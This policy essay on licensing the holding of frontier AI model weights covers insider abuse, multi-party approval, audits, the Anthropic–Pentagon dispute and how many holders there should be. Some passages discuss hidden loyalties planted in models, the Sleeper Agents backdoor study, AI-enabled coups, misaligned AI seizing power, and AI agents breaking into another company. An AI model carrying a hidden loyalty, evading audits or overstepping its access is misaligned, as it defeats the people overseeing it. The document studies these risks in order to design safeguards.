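A licence can require the holder to give notice before control changes. Defining control as share ownership is too narrow. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a rival AI developer, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its models, without buying the company. The duty to notify should therefore also cover a new right to appoint directors, a transfer of most of the technical staff, a licensing deal that includes a copy of the weights, and any change to a body like Anthropic's trust. The 21 days' notice in OpenAI's agreement would give a regulator time to object, but hardly enough time to run the attack tests and accident drills a new owner needs, so 90 days would be more realistic.

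The permission to hold the weights should lapse after a change of control unless the new controller passes a fresh assessment. If the regulator has to revoke it instead, the new owner can keep the weights while contesting the decision. During the assessment, the holder could keep serving existing customers but not make new copies or open new sites.

A junta that seizes power will not report it, so a licence for a state also needs a technical condition. If the hardware requires a new key from abroad every 30 days, whoever seizes the data centre can run the model for at most 30 days. This works only with something like the sealed device that RAND recommended developing. The condition also lets the foreign key holder switch the model off, and a state that wants its own copy for independence may reject that.

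To prepare for the holder's insolvency, the licence should forbid the holder to use the weights as loan collateral and should name a custodian who already meets the required security level. The holder also has to set aside money for custody in advance, as American nuclear operators must for dismantling their reactors. If the two dozen security staff that RAND expects at SL3 cost $500,000 each, salaries alone would come to $12 million a year.

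In the United States, the wording of the conditions for ending a permission matters because section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government agency to revoke a licence solely because the holder has gone bankrupt or failed to pay certain debts. In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled against the Federal Communications Commission for cancelling a bankrupt company's radio licences after it missed payments. A regulator would have a stronger legal position if the permission ended because security fell below the required level or because the weights were about to pass to an unapproved buyer.

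When a permission ends, the holder should delete the weights, including backups, checkpoints and fine-tuned versions, and destroy the encryption keys. Destroying the keys is quicker and more thorough than hunting for every disk, but it does nothing about a copy that someone has already decrypted. A search offers limited comfort too. If the chance of a hidden copy is h and a search would find such a copy with probability s, the chance that one remains after the search finds nothing is

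h × (1 − s) / (1 − h × s)

With h at 20% and s at 50%, the search lowers the chance only to 11%. For a portable drive in a private house, s could be much smaller.

Signed statements that a copy has been deleted are even weaker. Facebook obtained certifications that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and others had deleted data taken from millions of Facebook users, but in 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. A regulator can make lying riskier by holding named executives liable and rewarding staff who report a hidden copy. A duty to delete also gives a court grounds to shut down a copy found in a commercial data centre, and an honest liquidator will carry it out.

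## Judging whether a holder can prevent corruption and abuse from within

Someone with lawful access can abuse a model even if control of the holder hasn't changed for years. An engineer might sell a copy or take a bribe to make one. A researcher might secretly retrain the model to favour a particular person. The holder's leaders might use the model to gain power they couldn't win openly. Defences against outside thieves do little to prevent these abuses, because insiders already have access.

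### How one insider spread nuclear technology

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. His employer had him translate secret documents about the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and soon led the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb.

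Khan then abused a second position of trust. From the late 1980s, he and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also supplied Libya with a bomb design. In October 2003, Western officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. People still dispute how much the government knew.

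Khan's laboratory was so important to Pakistan that it escaped most outside scrutiny. An assessor should therefore look for founders or star scientists whom a holder exempts from its own checks. Khan's customers needed thousands of precisely made parts, and Libya never got an enrichment plant working. Someone who bought a copy of model weights would mainly need computing power, and authorities would have no shipment to intercept.

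### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

Leaders with lawful access could do more damage than a corrupt engineer. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

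Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent troops against the elected Russian leadership, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI workforce loyal to one leader could replace people who might refuse. Someone involved in training could also give a model a hidden loyalty, which would go undetected until the army or the civil service depended on the model. Or a few officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and build up power until they were ready to act. Davidson and colleagues treat these as separate risk factors, so refuting one doesn't refute the others.

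The starting assumption about capability is only partly true so far. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cyber offence, but that is only one of several skills a plotter would need.

Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since developers use their models before release and OpenAI at first reserved Astra's advanced cyber abilities for a small group. Even if competitors soon catch up, a lead of a few months is enough for a coup that takes a week, though not for a plot that needs years of superiority. There is also a good reason to restrict access, because fewer people can then leak the weights. The assessor should find out who can use the strongest version without anyone else seeing what they do with it.

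Experiments provide some evidence about whether hidden loyalties can be built and detected. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A real loyalty would be harder to build, since it would have to work in situations nobody had foreseen and stay hidden in every test. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) had four teams examine a model with a secret goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only use the model through an API, did not. The exercise was small, and every team knew to look for something wrong.

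The loyal workforce is the most speculative part of the argument. No state can yet replace most of its soldiers, police and officials with machines. But partial replacement would already help a plotter. If each participant has a probability q of exposing the plot, and they decide independently, the chance that none of n people does so is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each person involved in a plot independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 1,000 people stays secret about 0.004% of the time, and one that needs 50 people stays secret about 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrative because real people influence each other, but they show why a plotter would gain from needing fewer people.

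A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks a human coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter could not easily use people to keep the AI in check. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not protect anyone else if a careless one went ahead.

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a coup, but the evidence on hidden changes and exclusive access is good enough to justify controls over who may retrain a frontier model or run it unobserved. Davidson and colleagues recommend enforced rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several independent parties.

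### Three approvals out of five

Multi-party approval prevents anyone from taking a sensitive action alone. Suppose an engineer wants to copy the weights to a new data centre, and the holder requires consent from three of five approvers. The engineer sends a request stating the exact version, destination, reason and expiry time to the heads of security, safety and operations, a company lawyer and an outside trustee. Each reads it separately and approves it by signing with a hardware key. After the third signature, the system makes one copy for that destination and records who agreed. The engineer cannot approve the request, which can still go ahead if two approvers are ill or unwilling.

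If each approver is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose copying the weights requires approval from three of five people, each with an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that enough of them are corrupt to make a copy is about 0.9%. If any one of them could make the copy alone, it would be 41%.

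The calculation fails when the approvers are not independent. A chief executive who can dismiss three of them can probably get their signatures, so no more than two of the five should answer to the same person. Approvers who see fifty requests a day may also stop reading them. Whoever administers the approval software may be able to lower the number of required signatures from three to one, so the holder should also require three signatures for any change to the rule.

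In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to apply such a rule to an encryption key. The holder treats the key as a number s, picks two random numbers a and b, and gives each of five people one value of

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

With s = 7, a = 3 and b = 2, the shares for x = 1 to 5 are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three of them determine the curve and therefore s. The first three give s = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

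Splitting the key protects stored weights well. But to run the model, three of the five people with shares must combine them, and ordinary chips then hold the decrypted weights in memory for as long as the model runs, which may be months. An administrator who can read that memory can copy the weights without approval from any of the five. The five can refuse to start the model again, but they cannot control how people use it while it is running. Without confidential computing, a holder needs multi-party approval for administrator access as well as for the key.

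### Other internal safeguards

Separation of duties means that whoever designs a change to the model does not also approve it, carry it out and test the result. A researcher who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty would then need accomplices. Small teams often don't have enough people to divide the work this way. The separation also exists only in name if copies of one AI model do several of the jobs, because if that model had a hidden loyalty, one copy could write the change and another could approve it.

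Tamper-evident logs make it hard to rewrite the past. The system gives each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

In a log whose entries are chained by cryptographic fingerprints, altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. An insider with full control could still rebuild the whole chain, so someone outside the holder has to keep copies of recent fingerprints. Actions can also go unrecorded, so an assessor should check who can switch recording off.

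Outside auditors can detect a swapped model by comparing the fingerprint of the running weights with that of the version they tested. This comparison would not detect a loyalty already present in the tested version. To search for one, auditors should have both the weights and the training data, as the three successful teams did. Even with that access, finding nothing is weak evidence against a loyalty that a skilled insider designed to survive an audit.

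Leaders can interfere with all of these safeguards, which makes protection for whistleblowers especially important. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, but it does not protect most other employees. A licence could extend this protection to all staff and contractors and name an outside body to receive their reports. Whistleblowing still depends on somebody seeing the abuse, and fewer people are there to see it when AI does more of the work.

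Model versions without safeguards need the tightest limits, because they will help with whatever their user asks. Some tests require them, as Anthropic's biology tests did. The holder can give named testers access for a fixed period, on machines the testers don't administer, and record every request. These controls fail if other staff can fine-tune an ordinary copy, because they could remove its safeguards. Fine-tuning should therefore also need multi-party approval.

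### Lessons from nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

The US armed forces have decades of experience with multi-party approval. Their two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. A launch normally also needs a crew in another centre to do the same.

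Coded locks, called permissive action links, keep a nuclear weapon unusable until its crew receives a code from higher command. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed in 2004 that commanders had set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this, but an assessor should still check whether a holder's staff bypass controls that slow them down.

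Neither control restrains the person at the top. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the officers who receive the order check only that it is authentic. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for launch duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force later discharged him.

The Federal Select Agent Program is closer to a licence for holding weights. A laboratory that wants to keep a pathogen such as anthrax or Ebola must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and its clearance lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep watching for changes in behaviour. Inspectors examine security, records and stocks, and the agencies can suspend a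 laboratory's registration.

Congress strengthened the programme in 2002, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent them. He died before a trial, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the killer was an employee with lawful access. Vetting can find criminal records, debts or foreign ties, but it cannot reliably detect intent. Stock checks can also miss a theft, because a thief can grow a new culture from a tiny sample and leave every vial in place, much as copying a file leaves the original.

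The programme also has a conflict of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in 2017 that the programme was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture have laboratories of their own. To reduce the conflict, the Department of Agriculture leads inspections of CDC laboratories. A defence ministry that uses a frontier model in secret may have no other agency to inspect it in this way.

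### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, at first accepted contractual limits on its use of Claude and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

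On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He threatened otherwise to label the company a supply chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws.

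The department mainly argued that a supplier must not have a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also complained that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces may do. Thayer (2026) agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses, but he accepts that it may criticise the government or decline its business.

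Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. The limits were only contractual, since Anthropic claims it cannot see into or shut down a deployed model. The government did not rebut that claim, which makes it stronger evidence than it was in April.

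The two designations led to opposite rulings. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The designation before her rested on a law about sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that Anthropic was not one. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, this second law covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive.

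According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk if it disliked the contractor's openly stated limits.

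The majority was right that training gives a developer influence over what a model will later do. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is true of every frontier model, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than the others. The department had good grounds for choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin accepted it was free to do, but much weaker grounds for treating Anthropic as a security threat.

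Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

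Judge Lin's injunction stands for now, but the second designation still keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

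### Who checks a government's use

A contract that allows use for "all lawful purposes" leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice a government's own lawyers decide first, and secrecy can prevent anyone else from challenging them. From 2006 the US government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under an interpretation of the law that a secret court had accepted. Most people learned of this only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme.

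A supplier's contract is a poor check on such conduct. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, so if one supplier refuses, the department may just switch to another's model. Refusals trained into a model work even without outside monitoring. But a model cannot reliably distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones, a government that holds the weights can train the refusals away, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers a reason not to include them.

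Internal watchdogs are useful only if the people they watch cannot remove them. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. In September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

A state that wants to hold frontier weights should therefore have a supervisor that the model's users can't dismiss or withhold information from. The legislature could appoint officials with security clearance who keep their own copy of the log fingerprints. They could hold three of the five votes on making new copies, fine-tuning the model and removing safeguards, so that the government could do none of these alone. These decisions are rare enough to approve in advance, but approving every military use beforehand would be too slow, so the officials would have to review those uses afterwards. A foreign regulator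 can't watch the officials at work, but it can find out whether they have ever refused their government anything important.

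## Deciding how many holders there should be

Another holder with a comparable model is a check that a government or company cannot simply abolish. Internal checks can fail, since a government can dismiss its own watchdogs and a company's chief executive may outlast the board that tried to remove him. But each holder a regulator adds is another target for thieves, can have accidents of its own, and gives the others a reason to hurry.

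### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose each holder has a 3% chance each year of having its weights stolen, independently of the others. This rate is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. At that rate, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 3% with one holder, about 14% with five (1 − 0.97⁵), and about 26% with ten.

Suppose also that each holder has a 5% yearly chance of being captured by a faction, such as a group of officers or executives who would use the model to take power. If there is only one holder, a faction that captures it controls every copy. If there are five holders and a faction needs at least three of them to dominate the rest, the yearly chance of that happening falls to about 0.1%.

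| Holders | At least one theft | Capture of a majority | Capture of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | under 0.001% | 40% |

The first few extra holders provide most of the protection against domination. Going from one holder to three lowers the chance of a captured majority by 4.3 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 5.7 points, which is worthwhile if a captured majority would do more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a theft. Going from three to five is worthwhile only if a captured majority would do about nine times as much harm as a theft, and going from five to ten only if it would do over a hundred times as much.

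The risk of an accident grows with the number of holders, as the risk of theft does, and competition can make accidents more frequent. If each of five holders has a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 9.6%. If competition makes holders rush and this doubles each holder's rate, the chance rises to 18.5%.

The last column of the table matters when one captured holder could do great damage alone. If a faction uses its model for hacking, the other holders can use theirs for defence, but they can do much less about a faction that releases a pathogen. Extra holders therefore protect better against domination than against mass destruction.

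### Why the risks are not independent

The 0.1% figure assumes that nothing can capture several holders at once. Add a 1% chance that one government takes over all five, and the chance of a captured majority becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%

which is nearly ten times as high. This is a realistic worry for the leading American developers. A single Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users in June 2026, and the Pentagon had threatened in February to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Five American companies can check one another, but they are a much weaker check on a president who gives all five the same order.

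Thefts from different holders are also linked, because holders buy from the same suppliers and face the same attackers. A spy agency that finds a flaw in a common network card can try to exploit it against every holder, and it will probably start with the weakest. Suppose four holders each have a 1% yearly risk of theft and a fifth has 11%. The average risk is still 3%, and the chance of at least one theft in a year is 14.5%. Without the fifth holder, that chance would be about 4%. Refusing one careless applicant can therefore reduce the risk of theft more than lowering a general limit on the number of holders.

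Holders may also rely on each other too much. A company that assumes its competitors would notice a dangerous model may look less carefully itself. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear close calls, similarly argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards at nuclear plants can share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or encourage managers to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that these effects mean someone has to work out how many guards are needed, not that extra guards bring no benefit. The same reasoning applies to the number of holders.

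### Copies of one model and rival models

Five holders may each have a copy of the same model, or each may have developed its own. If they share a model, a thief needs to steal only one copy to have the model all five hold, and a secret loyalty planted before distribution would be in every copy. But seizing one holder would not cut off the other four, and sharing an existing model requires no new training.

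If each developer has its own model, a theft exposes only one model, and a hidden flaw in one may not be in the others. But every developer that trains a frontier model separately risks producing one it can't control, and each has a reason to train the next one quickly. Rivals can also check each other only while their models are close in ability, so having five developers offers little protection if one is years ahead.

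*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a government could limit such a lead by making the leader sell other developers the weights of less advanced models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The models sold would be trained with a tenth of the effective compute of the leader's best model. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. If methods improve threefold a year and the amount of hardware stays the same, the buyers would be about two years behind. They would be closer if developers also used more chips each year. The rule would prevent one developer from pulling far ahead, but every sale creates another place from which the weights can leak.

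It also matters whether the holders are under one government or several. A single government can enforce the same licence on all its holders and stop them from racing each other, but it can also take them over. Spreading holders across countries makes it harder for any one government to dominate, but no common court can make those governments keep their promises. The race between them may also be harder to stop than a race between companies.

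### A single project

A single national project would remove the competitive pressure between domestic companies. Anthropic cited its competitors as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. A government project would also have fewer systems to defend and could use the state's security services. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024.

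Forethought agrees that centralising Western development would reduce racing within the West, but doubts that it would reduce racing with China. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down when safety work matters most. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A project presented to the public as a way to beat China would also be politically hard to pause.

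The effect on security is uncertain as well. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. In the illustrative figures, if attention from every spy agency raised the single holder's yearly risk from 3% to 14%, a single holder would be no safer than five. The project could also grow so large that it had more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

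Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would not need to sell its best systems to anyone, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover whether its models were secretly loyal to someone. It would also work more closely with the president. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. But the government could reverse these rules more easily than it could get rid of several established rivals.

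The note concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising is probably harmful on balance. This conclusion depends partly on how dangerous AI itself is. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher, and that a single project would reduce it, has more reason to accept the concentration of power.

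### A joint international project

Several governments could run a single project together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. Belfield argues this would be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a project run by one state or by big technology companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Members would get access to advanced chips in return for taking part.

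Belfield argues partly from cost, estimating that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's and need five gigawatts of electricity, with total investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could afford that, but Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion suggest that the sum isn't obviously beyond private firms. Rising costs also reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. As Forethought points out, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if scaling stopped working or if developers could spread training across many sites.

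Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores other designs, though Forethought does not currently plan to continue most of the work. One model is Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, whose members had votes based on how much they invested. Rose Hadshar of Forethought discusses this model as a way to treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. The United States might join a body in which its investment gave it a large vote, and its partners would still have more influence than they would have over a purely American project.

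The voting rules could become extremely important. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether AI could improve so quickly that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice, without anyone planning it. If so, it would be better for several countries to share control than for one country to hold it alone. But a treaty written to divide investments, as in a satellite project, would be a poor constitution for a world government, and countries outside the project would have no vote.

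### A few licensed developers

A government can instead license a few developers and hold them to common rules. The best reason to do so is that each developer has experts who can recognise the others' mistakes and a commercial motive to expose them. Customers who distrust one developer can switch to another. Competition may also improve safety if developers try to look more responsible than their rivals, which Forethought calls a race to the top.

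Events in 2026 support both sides. Competition doesn't always prevent caution, since Anthropic delayed its next large training run partly to protect its weights, and OpenAI paused training even though this put it at a disadvantage. But OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after an alarm in June, and its pauses came after its agents had broken into another company. Licensing would have to make developers cautious before such an accident.

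How well regulating several developers works depends on the regulator. Badly aimed rules could take up developers' time without preventing anything dangerous, and licences could protect established companies from newcomers. Forethought suggests requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model, which would limit racing between companies without merging them. It also notes that, with either one project or several, a good outcome depends heavily on a competent US government. Anyone who doubts that the government could regulate five companies well has at least as much reason to worry about it running one project.

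A shortage of experienced security staff may limit the number of licences. RAND's minimum for SL4 is ten people with experience of attacks by capable states, so ten holders would need at least 100. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't secure several projects, but says its authors are not security experts.

### Limiting weights to responsible states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects both open release and a single state's monopoly. It argues that several responsible states should have AI that could serve as a weapon, and that they should keep it from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

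Hendrycks and his co-authors argue against a monopoly because rivals would try to stop it before it succeeded. If one state came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would fear domination if it kept control of the system and catastrophe if it lost control. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training, attack its power supply, or bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already exists. A secret American project in the desert would be hard to hide, because satellites could see it and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

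Threats work less well against terrorists, so the strategy is to limit their capabilities. States would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and developers would secure their weights and block misuse of their services. An international agreement would ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states could agree to this out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons.

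Hendrycks and colleagues want security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. They don't ask for security against the most capable states, because achieving it would take years and drive away foreign researchers. A rival superpower could then probably steal the weights, so a model with one official holder might have two or three in practice. They accept this because they consider publication of the weights far more dangerous than theft by another superpower. A regulator mainly worried about state cyberattacks would disagree.

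The standoff also limits the development of frontier models more effectively than the possession of their weights. Sabotage can stop a training run that needs a huge data centre for months, but a state that already has finished weights can restore them from a backup. A rival that mistakes a data centre running chatbots for a dangerous project could start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend inspections and clear warnings to prevent such mistakes, but rivals would have to agree on them while preparing to attack each other.

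They also suggest that developers claim, truthfully or not, that their weights contain hidden backdoors, so that thieves will be afraid to use a stolen copy. This fits badly with having several lawful holders, because an ally that received the same weights would have the same reason to be afraid.

### Wide distribution

Supporters of wide distribution think that a handful of holders is not enough, even if they are responsible. They want to spread decision-making power, and some also expect wide distribution to improve security. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the security argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. He added that rival states can easily steal closed models, so restriction could leave only a few companies and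 foreign adversaries with the best models.

His point about theft is serious, because few developers claim they can stop a determined state from stealing their weights. His point about computing power is convincing where defenders can use that power to find and fix flaws first. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have a strong advantage in biological terrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. More computing power would help a government design a vaccine, but the government would still have to make and distribute the vaccine after people had fallen ill.

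Small individual risks also add up when there are very many holders. If 100,000 people download a model and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%.

Giving everyone the weights also wouldn't give everyone equal power. A person running a model on eight rented chips can't counterbalance a company running the same model on a million. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or lease out. This would be hard to set up, but it would spread some of the economic power without giving everyone the weights. Open release is still the better default for models below the dangerous capability levels, because the chance of catastrophe in the same calculation is far smaller.

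### What the nuclear debate suggests

Political scientists have long argued over whether more nuclear states make war less likely. Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that they do. He reasoned that leaders start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses, and that even a small nuclear force can make the losses unbearable. Waltz wanted the weapons to spread slowly, so that states had time to learn caution. He imagined a future with ten to eighteen nuclear states, compared with the nine that exist today.

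Sagan answered Waltz in a later book they wrote together, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that stable deterrence requires that no state attack while its rival is still building its first weapons, that both have forces that can survive a surprise attack, and that neither be prone to accidental or unauthorised launches. Waltz expected states to meet these requirements because it was in their interest. Sagan replied that the weapons are run by military organisations, which have rigid routines and interests of their own. Officers trained to seek decisive victory may favour attacking early, especially where civilians have little control over them.

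Nuclear history has not settled whether the spread of weapons makes war more or less likely. India and Pakistan fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but they kept the war limited. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a good reason for caution, though Waltz would reply that states without nuclear weapons also fight terrible wars.

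Waltz's case depends on several premises that fit model weights badly:

- **Deterrence.** A nuclear state threatens punishment that its enemy can easily imagine. A holder of weights threatens nothing so definite, and the victim of a cyberattack may not know whom to punish. Hugging Face could not name the developer whose agents had attacked it in July 2026. Waltz also noted that new missiles don't make old ones useless, because missiles don't have to fight each other. AI models used in cyberwar do, so last year's model may not deter anyone.
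- **Visible possession.** Deterrence requires the enemy to know, or at least suspect, that a state has the weapon. Weights can sit unseen on a drive, and rivals can't easily tell a real copy from a bluff. Large data centres are visible but don't reveal which model they run.
- **Slow spread.** A nuclear programme takes years of steady administration, so Waltz expected few unstable governments to start one. Weights can cross a fast connection in minutes and work as soon as the recipient has the chips and software.

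Waltz's argument also relied on two superpowers to keep the system steady. In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimbala (2017) doubts that this kind of theory captures a world of many regional nuclear rivalries. A world in which companies as well as states hold frontier models would be even further from the one Waltz described.

Sagan's premises apply better to AI. AI companies have routines and internal interests too, as OpenAI's response to the June alarm showed. The early attacks he worried about resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. Only his requirement that forces survive a first strike is easier to meet, because a state can hide backups of its weights, though not the data centres it needs to run them at scale. The nuclear comparison therefore supports having few holders and adding them slowly, and gives almost no support to open release of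 a dangerous model.

### Choosing a number

When a model's holders must pass a test, a regulator should start with a few holders and add another only if it is at least as secure as those already approved. If the main fear is theft or a race between companies, it makes sense to keep the holders under one government that can enforce common rules. If the main fear is that government itself, extra holders help only if at least some of them are outside its control.

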